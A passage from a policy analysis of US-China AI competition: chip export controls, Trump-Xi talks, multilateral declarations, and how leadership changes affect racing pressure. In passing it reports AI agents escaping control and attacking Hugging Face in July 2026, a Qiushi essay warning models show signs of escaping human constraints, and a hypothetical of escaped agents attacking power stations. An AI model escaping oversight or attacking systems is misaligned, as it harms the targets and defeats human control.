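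A rule published on September 30, 2025, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of. The administration suspended it for a year from November 10 as part of a truce with Xi, according to the Federal Register (2025).

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits. Officials had previously refused licences for chips this powerful by default, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application separately. Sellers must show that exports won't leave American customers short, have the chips tested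 in the United States, and send China no more than half as many as they ship to American customers.

| Date | Step | Relation to earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Trump restricts ZTE, Huawei and others | New, though he soon reversed himself on ZTE |
| October 2022 | Biden restricts advanced chips for all of China | Continued and widened Trump's policy |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the diffusion rule | Widened his own policy |
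| April 2025 | Trump restricts the H20 | Continued and tightened Biden's policy |
| May 2025 | Trump stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Reversed Biden |
| July 2025 | Trump allows the H20 | Reversed himself |
| September 2025 | Trump restricts blacklisted firms' subsidiaries | Tightened |
| November 2025 | Trump suspends the subsidiaries rule | Reversed himself |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200 | Reversed Biden |
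| November 2026 | Trump restricts rented computing | Tightened beyond Biden's policy |

Biden tightened chip controls throughout his term, while Trump changed direction three times between April and November 2025. Trump's biggest concession to China came 11 months after he took office. The theory that a new president brings a new policy fits the diffusion rule well but the rest of Trump's record badly. Lobbying by Nvidia and bargaining with Xi explain more of that record. But Biden faced the same rivalry with China, and Nvidia wanted to sell chips there during his term too, yet he didn't loosen the controls, so it still mattered who was president.

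### Many approvals, few deliveries

The H200 decision looked like a large transfer of computing power. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is more than four times what Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites people who told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

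None of these chips had shipped by May, and Kessler told Congress in July there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips in the three months to October 25. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, those sales would equal roughly 90,000 H200s, a tenth of the number approved. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

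Much of the delay came from Beijing. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic processors and had told some of them in January that they could buy H200s only in special circumstances, such as for development labs and university research.

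### Where American policy stood in December 2026

Chinese developers that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. It requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and an operator may also need a licence to use chips it already has for such a customer (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

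Congress is close to going further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that party leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips remotely.
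- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other way to detect diversion.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking tools, and would impose American controls on foreign firms if negotiations failed.

Congress hasn't passed the package yet, but it has passed a defence bill every year for decades. As statutes, these bills would do more than any earlier step to stop a sitting or future president from reversing chip policy. But the Blackwell ban might expire before Trump leaves office. If it took effect this month and ran for only 18 months, it would end in mid-2028.

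A year earlier, the White House and Nvidia had persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on chips. Trump was president and Republicans controlled both chambers in both years. One difference was Nvidia's reputation. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had identified a former executive of Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer in Singapore, as a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

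The scandal can't be the whole explanation, because a House committee had already approved an earlier version of AI Overwatch by 42 votes to 2 in January. The main dispute that month was among Republicans. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, accused the bill's critics of repeating Nvidia's lobbying points, while Trump's adviser David Sacks endorsed a post attacking the bill (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)). Democrats also support the restrictions, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker next January, has promised to work for them. The handover in Congress is therefore unlikely to soften policy toward China.

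### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's official plans mostly concern putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Xi promoted the same programme in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), and valued China's core "smart economy" industries at more than a trillion yuan (about $140 billion). He didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. He called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control".

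A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of what a government does in private. Spending is harder to fake, and China spends much less on AI than the United States. Stanford HAI counted $9.3 billion of private AI investment in China in 2024, less than a tenth of the American figure. This excludes much state money, but the largest state sums have gone to chipmaking. China's third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, while Amazon expected to invest almost four times as much in 2026 alone.

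In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15%. Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from those figures. Epoch estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Efficient training methods, rented and smuggled chips, and published American research probably all help Chinese developers keep up.

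Some Chinese companies say they are aiming for the most powerful systems. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that AGI was its goal and that it was short of chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang and Wu may be trying to attract talent and investors, as American executives do, and their companies' ambitions don't show that the Chinese state is racing.

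Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Some evidence suggests otherwise. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Also, a secret state project would not appear in public plans.

The chips waiting in Hong Kong are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than any speech. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would have let in 600,000 powerful processors, especially when its developers were complaining of a shortage. Beijing instead gave up computing power now to protect its own chipmakers. Someone who believes China is racing can answer that Beijing expects a long race and wants a chip supply that no American president can cut off, and that the exception for development labs kept the most important research going.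 That fits the facts, but it describes a race over decades, which gives little support to the idea that the United States must sprint because China is sprinting.

China is competing for influence over how the world uses AI. *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, urges the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese systems. This kind of competition rewards cheap, widely available models. It could still make developers hurry, but the losing side would lose customers and influence, not its independence.

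### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning about advanced AI under the name Qing Yuan (青原). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals that people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27.

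The essay also complains, without naming the United States, about a country that repeatedly imposes unilateral export controls. It argues that this has weakened trust between the major powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health.

Qiushi wouldn't print a claim like this if party leaders considered it absurd, so the essay is good evidence that concern about losing control is now respectable in Beijing, but it doesn't show that any Chinese developer has slowed down. The warning also suits Chinese diplomacy, because it makes chip controls look like an obstacle to human survival. An earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026), used the escape of OpenAI's agents in July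 2026 to criticize America's market-led approach. It also criticized the European Union for regulating too strictly, so it wasn't a call for a halt.

### Washington's calendar and Beijing's

If Chinese policy follows American policy, Chinese decisions should come soon after American ones. Several did:

| American step | President | What China did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first national chip controls | Biden | July 2023: announced export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips |
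| December 2, 2024: more chip controls | Biden | December 3: banned exports of both metals to the United States |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed | Trump | July 31: questioned Nvidia about the chip's security, then discouraged purchases |
| September 30, 2025: subsidiaries rule published | Trump | October 9: announced much wider controls on rare earths |
| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Trump | January 2026: limited purchases to special circumstances |

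China retaliated against both Biden and Trump, sometimes within days. It responded to the particular restriction rather than to the president's party. None of these steps followed a change of president. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, on the day Trump returned to office in 2025, but it had trained the model while Biden was president.

China has made its long-term plans on its own schedule. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, when Obama was president and the later US controls on AI chips did not yet exist. In July 2017, before Trump acted against ZTE, it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "AI Plus" first appeared in a Chinese government report in March 2024, while Biden was president, and the latest five-year plan began in 2026 because the previous one had ended.

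The chip funds give some support to both views. China launched them in 2014, 2019 and 2024, at five-year intervals that don't match events in Washington. But the funds grew faster after Biden's controls. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, rising from about 139 billion yuan to 204 billion, and the third, which came after the controls, was 69% larger than the second, at 344 billion. American pressure may explain the faster growth, though ChatGPT had also made AI chips look far more valuable by then.

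People who think China is mainly reacting can point out that its technology companies preferred Nvidia for years, even though government planners wanted them to use domestic chips. American controls gave those companies a commercial need for another supplier, because they might lose Nvidia overnight. People who think China follows its own course can reply that Beijing kept pushing domestic chips after Trump allowed sales of the H20 and the H200. If the controls had caused the policy, relaxing them should have weakened it.

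That reply would be stronger if Chinese officials had reason to trust the relaxation. Trump had restricted the H20 and allowed it again within three months, and Congress was already trying to overrule him on the H200. An official who expected another reversal would have refused the chips even if American controls were the only reason China wanted domestic ones. The dates therefore can't show whether China was acting on an old ambition to make its own chips or on a lasting distrust of American policy.

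Tightening and loosening the controls have had unequal effects. China responded to new restrictions with restrictions of its own, but it didn't go back to American chips when the United States allowed sales. A future president who lifted the controls would probably calm the race less than earlier presidents intensified it by imposing them. As Huawei's chips improve each year, a president who wants to tighten the controls again will also have less to withhold.

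## Talks between US and Chinese leaders

Chip controls are meant to slow a rival without its consent. Leaders can also try to agree to slow down together, so that neither side has to fear losing because it was careful. Presidents Biden and Trump have both talked to Xi Jinping about AI, but neither obtained a limit on the pace of its development.

### What each kind of agreement needs

A shared limit would reduce racing pressure the most. The two countries might, for example, agree not to train models above a certain size until they had passed tests both sides accepted. Each would have less reason to hurry if it believed the other was complying.

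Inspectors could check part of such a limit. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images, so outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips a country is running, but they can't see what the chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of any model they train, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's records. His proposal would require both countries to let foreigners examine their most valuable computers.

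A promise to keep people in charge of weapons is harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software in minutes.

Reporting accidents takes less trust. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, and Chinese engineers could check it against activity on their own networks. But a government that reports an accident also reveals what its country's systems can do. The other government also has to take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

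Each side can also learn from talks how close the other is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to pace themselves when they can see each other's progress. Former American officials told Chow that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). But officials can bluff, and the country that's ahead may not want to share information.

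### What Biden and Trump got

| Meeting | US president | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | Biden | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024, Geneva | Biden | One meeting of officials, with no joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden | Written statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| October 2025, Busan | Trump | No AI agreement |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
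| September 2026, Washington | Trump | Incident channel, and a dialogue planned for November |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump | Spoken understanding on military decisions, according to the US side |

In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round of talks in the eight months before Biden left office.

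The Lima statement came 11 days after Trump won the 2024 election. Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. They gave up little, because American policy already required a person to be involved and neither country had to change its weapons or admit inspectors. Still, it was a specific commitment on a military use of AI, a kind of commitment China had mostly avoided.

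Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, in Busan, dealt with tariffs, chipmaking tools and rare earths, according to Chris Miller's *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق* (2026) ("The next battle is the chip war"). Seven months later they agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The president hadn't changed, so the cause was probably more capable models, since Anthropic had just built Mythos, its flaw-finding model. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, saying that the two countries wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This was an easy place to start because neither government gains anything when criminals get such tools.

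### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

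The White House gave no date for opening the US-China communication channel for AI incidents and didn't define which incidents count or what each side has to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

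Trump ruled out a slowdown straight after the visit, telling reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States was ahead by a year or more. He also didn't want to share information, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." So of the three kinds of agreement, he had clearly accepted only the incident channel.

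In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lead makes a country more willing to pause only if its government fears losing control of AI. A president who calls such fears a hoax would have a reason to keep going if the country were ahead.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

The two governments give different dates for their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said it took place in September, during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side described the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

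On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the law professor Gilad Abiri proposed that the countries go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News) gave November 27 as the confirmed date for the US-China AI dialogue. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, but China's commerce ministry had announced the November 23–24 farm talks the day after they ended (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). A delay would not be surprising. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA, in *Warm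 embrace, fragile truce*, that the Nvidia spying scandal had probably made AI safety talks less likely, and that infighting in Washington had left Chinese officials unsure whom to talk to.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved, and that competition over AI would continue regardless (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is a much weaker commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found it in no written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry wrote that AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's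 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole campaign once.

Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*), but he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

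Biden and Trump have each had one confirmed round of AI talks between US and Chinese officials. Trump's round had a wider agenda and was led by more senior officials, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, but Biden got the clearer commitment. Trump's talks run alongside bargaining over tariffs, rare earths and chip sales. This gives both governments a reason to keep meeting, but a trade dispute could stop the AI talks too. The current trade truce ends on January 10, 2027.

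### Agreements among many countries

Changes of government show up more clearly in multilateral declarations, which leaders can sign or refuse quickly. The two main series of meetings have been on AI in general and on its responsible military use, the latter known as REAIM.

| Meeting | US president | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Biden | Endorsed | Endorsed |
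| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Biden | Signed | Signed |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Biden | Endorsed | Declined |
| Paris, February 2025 | Trump | Declined | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Trump | Declined | Declined |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Trump | Endorsed | Endorsed |

At the Bletchley summit, governments warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit, three weeks after Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration. Labour had by then replaced the Conservative government that hosted Bletchley, but British officials said they objected to the vague text. The change in leadership therefore seems to explain the American refusal better than the British one.

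The United States endorsed all three texts under Biden and one of three under Trump, which suggests that the change of president may have mattered. But China's answers varied just as much, and Xi was in charge every time. The texts also differed. Trump's government could accept the Delhi declaration partly because its commitments were voluntary and general. At the same summit, one of his advisers said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

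Biden's administration also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Under it, armed forces should test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. The first version included a call for human control over nuclear decisions, but the administration removed that passage before inviting other countries to join that November. Little work on the declaration has been publicly visible since Biden left office.

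None of these texts provides for inspections or penalties, so a new government that abandons one changes expectations more than weapons. China still seems interested in rules on military AI when other countries help to write them. In November 2026 it agreed with the Netherlands, which had hosted the first REAIM summit, to support multilateral governance of military AI, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي*.

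### Can hawks make deals that doves can't?

Richard Nixon built his career on fighting communism, so when he visited Beijing in 1972, few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it. People have said ever since that only Nixon could go to China. If that's right, a president known as a hawk (someone tough on rivals) might have the best chance of reaching an AI agreement with China.

The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi formalized the idea in 1998. Voters can't easily judge an agreement, but they know whether a hawk or a dove is proposing it. A dove might want a deal whatever its terms, while a hawk would normally oppose one, so voters infer that a hawk's deal must be unusually good. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea in 2019 by asking Americans about a fictional president, and found that people approved more of conciliation when it came from a hawk. Their respondents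 didn't hear months of attacks on the deal, as real voters would.

Getting a treaty approved is harder, because it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that dovish presidents can still win approval but have to make concessions to hawkish senators in return for their support. Obama won approval for the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 after promising about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Jimmy Carter backed a new missile, the MX, while trying to win votes for the SALT II treaty, but the Senate never voted on the treaty.

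Similar concessions could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. A Democratic president might have to offer more money for military AI or tighter chip controls, which would restore some of the racing pressure the treaty was supposed to remove. A hawkish president could probably get the same treaty with fewer concessions.

A hawkish leader can reassure voters at home about a treaty, but he has to want one first, and the qualities that reassure those voters can worry the other side. Trump may no longer have a hawkish reputation. He allowed Nvidia chip sales to China that leading Republicans want to block, and an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees him as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. Senators who already think he is too generous to Xi won't treat his signature as proof that an agreement is tough.

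Trump's talks with North Korea are also a warning that a tough reputation can help a leader open negotiations without producing terms that anyone can check. Trump threatened Kim Jong Un with "fire and fury" in 2017 and met him in Singapore the next year, which would have been much harder for a Democrat. They signed a short statement about denuclearization that included no inspections. The talks broke down in 2019, and North Korea went on building weapons.

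### When the leader leaves

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would get along "as long as you and I are in charge", CNA reported. Trump has to leave office in January 2029. If an agreement depends on the two men getting along, Chinese officials have little reason to accept a burdensome limit now, because the next president could drop the agreement after China had already slowed down. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects trouble even sooner, when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and told CNA that "the window to really preserve this detente is closing".

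Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful in September. He saw the working groups and military contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need to talk regularly.

Past agreements give some support to both men's views. In 2018 Trump pulled out of Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. Obama had never put the deal to the Senate as a treaty. The Senate did approve Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences, by 88 votes to 2, and it lasted 30 years before George W. Bush withdrew. The hotline that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up in 1963 has lasted through every change of leader since, and through the collapse of the Soviet Union.

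Biden's talks are a less clear example of diplomacy ending when the president who began it leaves office. The Geneva channel had already gone quiet while he was president, and Trump later started another. The Lima statement has no expiry date, and Trump hasn't disowned it. But he rescinded Biden's framework that barred American agencies from removing people from nuclear decisions. The published part of NSPM-11 has no equivalent ban, though other nuclear policies may still contain one.

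The hotline probably lasted because it was useful in a crisis and didn't stop anyone from building anything. An AI incident channel would have the same advantages if officials could decide who answers it. But a limit on the pace of development would cost companies money for as long as it lasted, and a presidential candidate could promise to end it.

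## Separating a leader's effect from the effect of the times

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, investors put more money into AI, politicians talked more about a race with China, and developers had fewer federal rules to follow. Trump cut the rules, but investment was already rising under Biden. The Chinese company DeepSeek also gave people a new reason to talk about a race when it released its R1 model on the day Trump took office.

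On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI risks (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025), and DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Washington Times (2025) mentioned the revocation and a Chinese firm's advances in a single sentence. On January 21, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure (Mintz, *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments*, 2025). Work on its first site, in Texas, had started in 2024.

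Trump clearly caused the revocation of Biden's AI order. The Republican platform had called the order "dangerous", experts told Fortune (2024) that he would repeal it, and Kamala Harris almost certainly wouldn't have. DeepSeek would have released R1 whoever won the election. Trump was partly responsible for Stargate, because he promised faster permits, but companies had to find the money.

### Events that coincided with political changes

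Several other events in AI happened close to a change in government or advisers:

| Date | Event in AI | Political change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go | Trump wins the presidency eight months later |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Republicans win the House the same month |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump returns to office the same day |
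| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | Trump's AI adviser had changed jobs two weeks earlier |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Britain gets a new prime minister |

AI advances such as AlphaGo and ChatGPT could have changed policy under any leader. Many analysts trace Beijing's urgency about AI to AlphaGo, although China published its plan to lead the world in AI six months after Trump's first inauguration, which makes the plan look like a response to him. Someone who ignored ChatGPT might likewise credit the new Republican House with the surge in AI bills.

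An incident can prompt a policy only after officials learn of it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents that happened before the Hugging Face attack but came to light after it: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The RubyGems incident came before Trump's June order on testing models, but it can't have prompted the order if his officials didn't yet know about it.

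Public opinion is another possible cause. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that by October 2026 nearly eight in ten Americans wanted the development of powerful AI slowed or halted. The questions differed, so the figures don't measure how far opinion moved, but voters wanted rules well before the 2026 incidents.

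### What changed while Trump was president

The president was the same from late January 2025 to December 2026, so a change of president can't explain what changed in that period, and quite a lot did. The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump’s ear now?* describes the administration's AI policy for most of the first year as deregulating and out-innovating China, and says it "had the coherence of a bumper sticker". Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws fits that description. Jon Bateman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), called the order a major win for the "Tech Right", a group of Silicon Valley figures who had helped Trump get re-elected.

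Six months later Trump was asking companies for early access to their models. By the end of 2026 he had also agreed to an AI incident channel with China and got six companies to promise outside audits. He still opposed binding rules. In September he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

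The Week's *AI* reports three explanations for the turn toward testing from Tina Nguyen of The Verge: Anthropic's Mythos model frightened national security officials, other countries began writing their own rules, and David Sacks, who had argued for light regulation, lost his job as AI czar in March. Sacks's departure is disputed, since a senior White House adviser said at the time that he would remain czar while co-chairing a science council (Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, about two weeks after Sacks took the new role, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of his change of role from the effect of the model.

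The events of May are more helpful. On May 21, Trump was due to sign the order on testing models. According to news reports collected in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Sacks phoned him that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, and Trump called off the signing. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied him. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied this. Lee (2026) concluded in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that the administration's permissive attitude had outweighed the evidence from Mythos.

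Trump still signed a milder version of the order in June. If the reports are right, Sacks was able to delay the order by a few weeks and perhaps help weaken it, even after changing jobs, but he couldn't prevent it. Mythos therefore looks like the main reason there was an order. His change of job may still have mattered, since an adviser who worked in the White House every day might have stopped the draft much earlier.

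Jay Clayton's appointment explains less, because he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force four months after the order and five days after the White House accord. CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* reported that he would probably stay on as director of national intelligence, so the AI role went to someone whose main job was security. The administration has since worked on incident reporting and set deadlines for the accord, but it would have had to respond to the summer's incidents whoever was in charge. Clayton also did not simply take over Sacks's influence. In October the Hindustan Times article still counted Sacks among the opponents of regulation who had prevailed with Trump, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had long worried about AI's risks.

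Some of what changed in 2026 had little to do with caution. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute described a "vibe shift" in the administration, whose first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. According to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), Washington temporarily limited access to Anthropic's new models and extended the limits to OpenAI's GPT 5.6, apparently at Trump's sole discretion. Any president would probably have wanted some control over the release of models that good at hacking, but most others would probably have written a general rule instead of deciding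 case by case.

### China as a comparison

AI policy can change substantially without a new leader, as it has in China. Under Xi Jinping, China endorsed one text on military AI and declined to endorse the next. In November 2026, Qiushi published a warning about losing control, a few months after Trump's officials had become more worried about the most capable models. Neither country had changed its leader that year. The simplest explanation for the shared concern is that both governments could see the same models improving.

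Economists often separate such effects by subtraction. Suppose racing pressure, measured on some scale, rises by five points in a country with a new leader and by four in a similar country that kept its leader. The four points probably reflect events that affected both countries, which leaves one point as the new leader's effect.

The subtraction works only if the new leader has no effect on the second country. That assumption fails for the United States and China, which respond to each other's chip controls within days. If Trump's return caused three of China's four points, it could have caused up to four in the United States, but subtraction would find only one. A comparison with China can therefore understate the effect of American presidents.

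### Britain, South Korea and Germany

Keir Starmer's Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives as Britain's governing party in July 2024. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the time Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with Washington.

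That same month Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration and, three days after the summit ended, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or free speech. The change came seven months after Starmer took office but less than four weeks after Trump did. Sunak's government had created the institute, and Starmer's kept it and much of its work. The American election may therefore have changed how the British government talked about AI more than the British election did.

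Britain's next change of leader was within the same party. Starmer resigned in June 2026, and Andy Burnham replaced him on July 20. The Chatham House commentary predicted that Burnham would be less vocal about technology than Starmer. He had said little about AI by the time he took over, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He broke up the technology department but promoted Starmer's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

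The expectation about Burnham was reasonable, but events made it out of date within months. In the run-up to December's G20 summit, he was calling for an international agreement to keep people in control of AI and promising to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had spoken with AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, which briefed him on the growing risks. He warned that systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. The release also mentions a recent attack on Britain's welfare department.

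His government kept Starmer's interest in national self-reliance. In April 2026 Starmer's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called AI the engine of both economic and "hard power" (Kendall, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, 2026). In October Narayan said Britain couldn't rely entirely on technology built overseas, and the government announced support for British chip design and £165 million for biosecurity (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That month Narayan also announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

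South Korea offers a cleaner test because AI had nothing to do with its change of leader. President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law in December 2024. Parliament impeached him, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, won an early election in June. Selection, where fear of falling behind in AI influences who becomes leader, is therefore much less of a problem here than in most comparisons.

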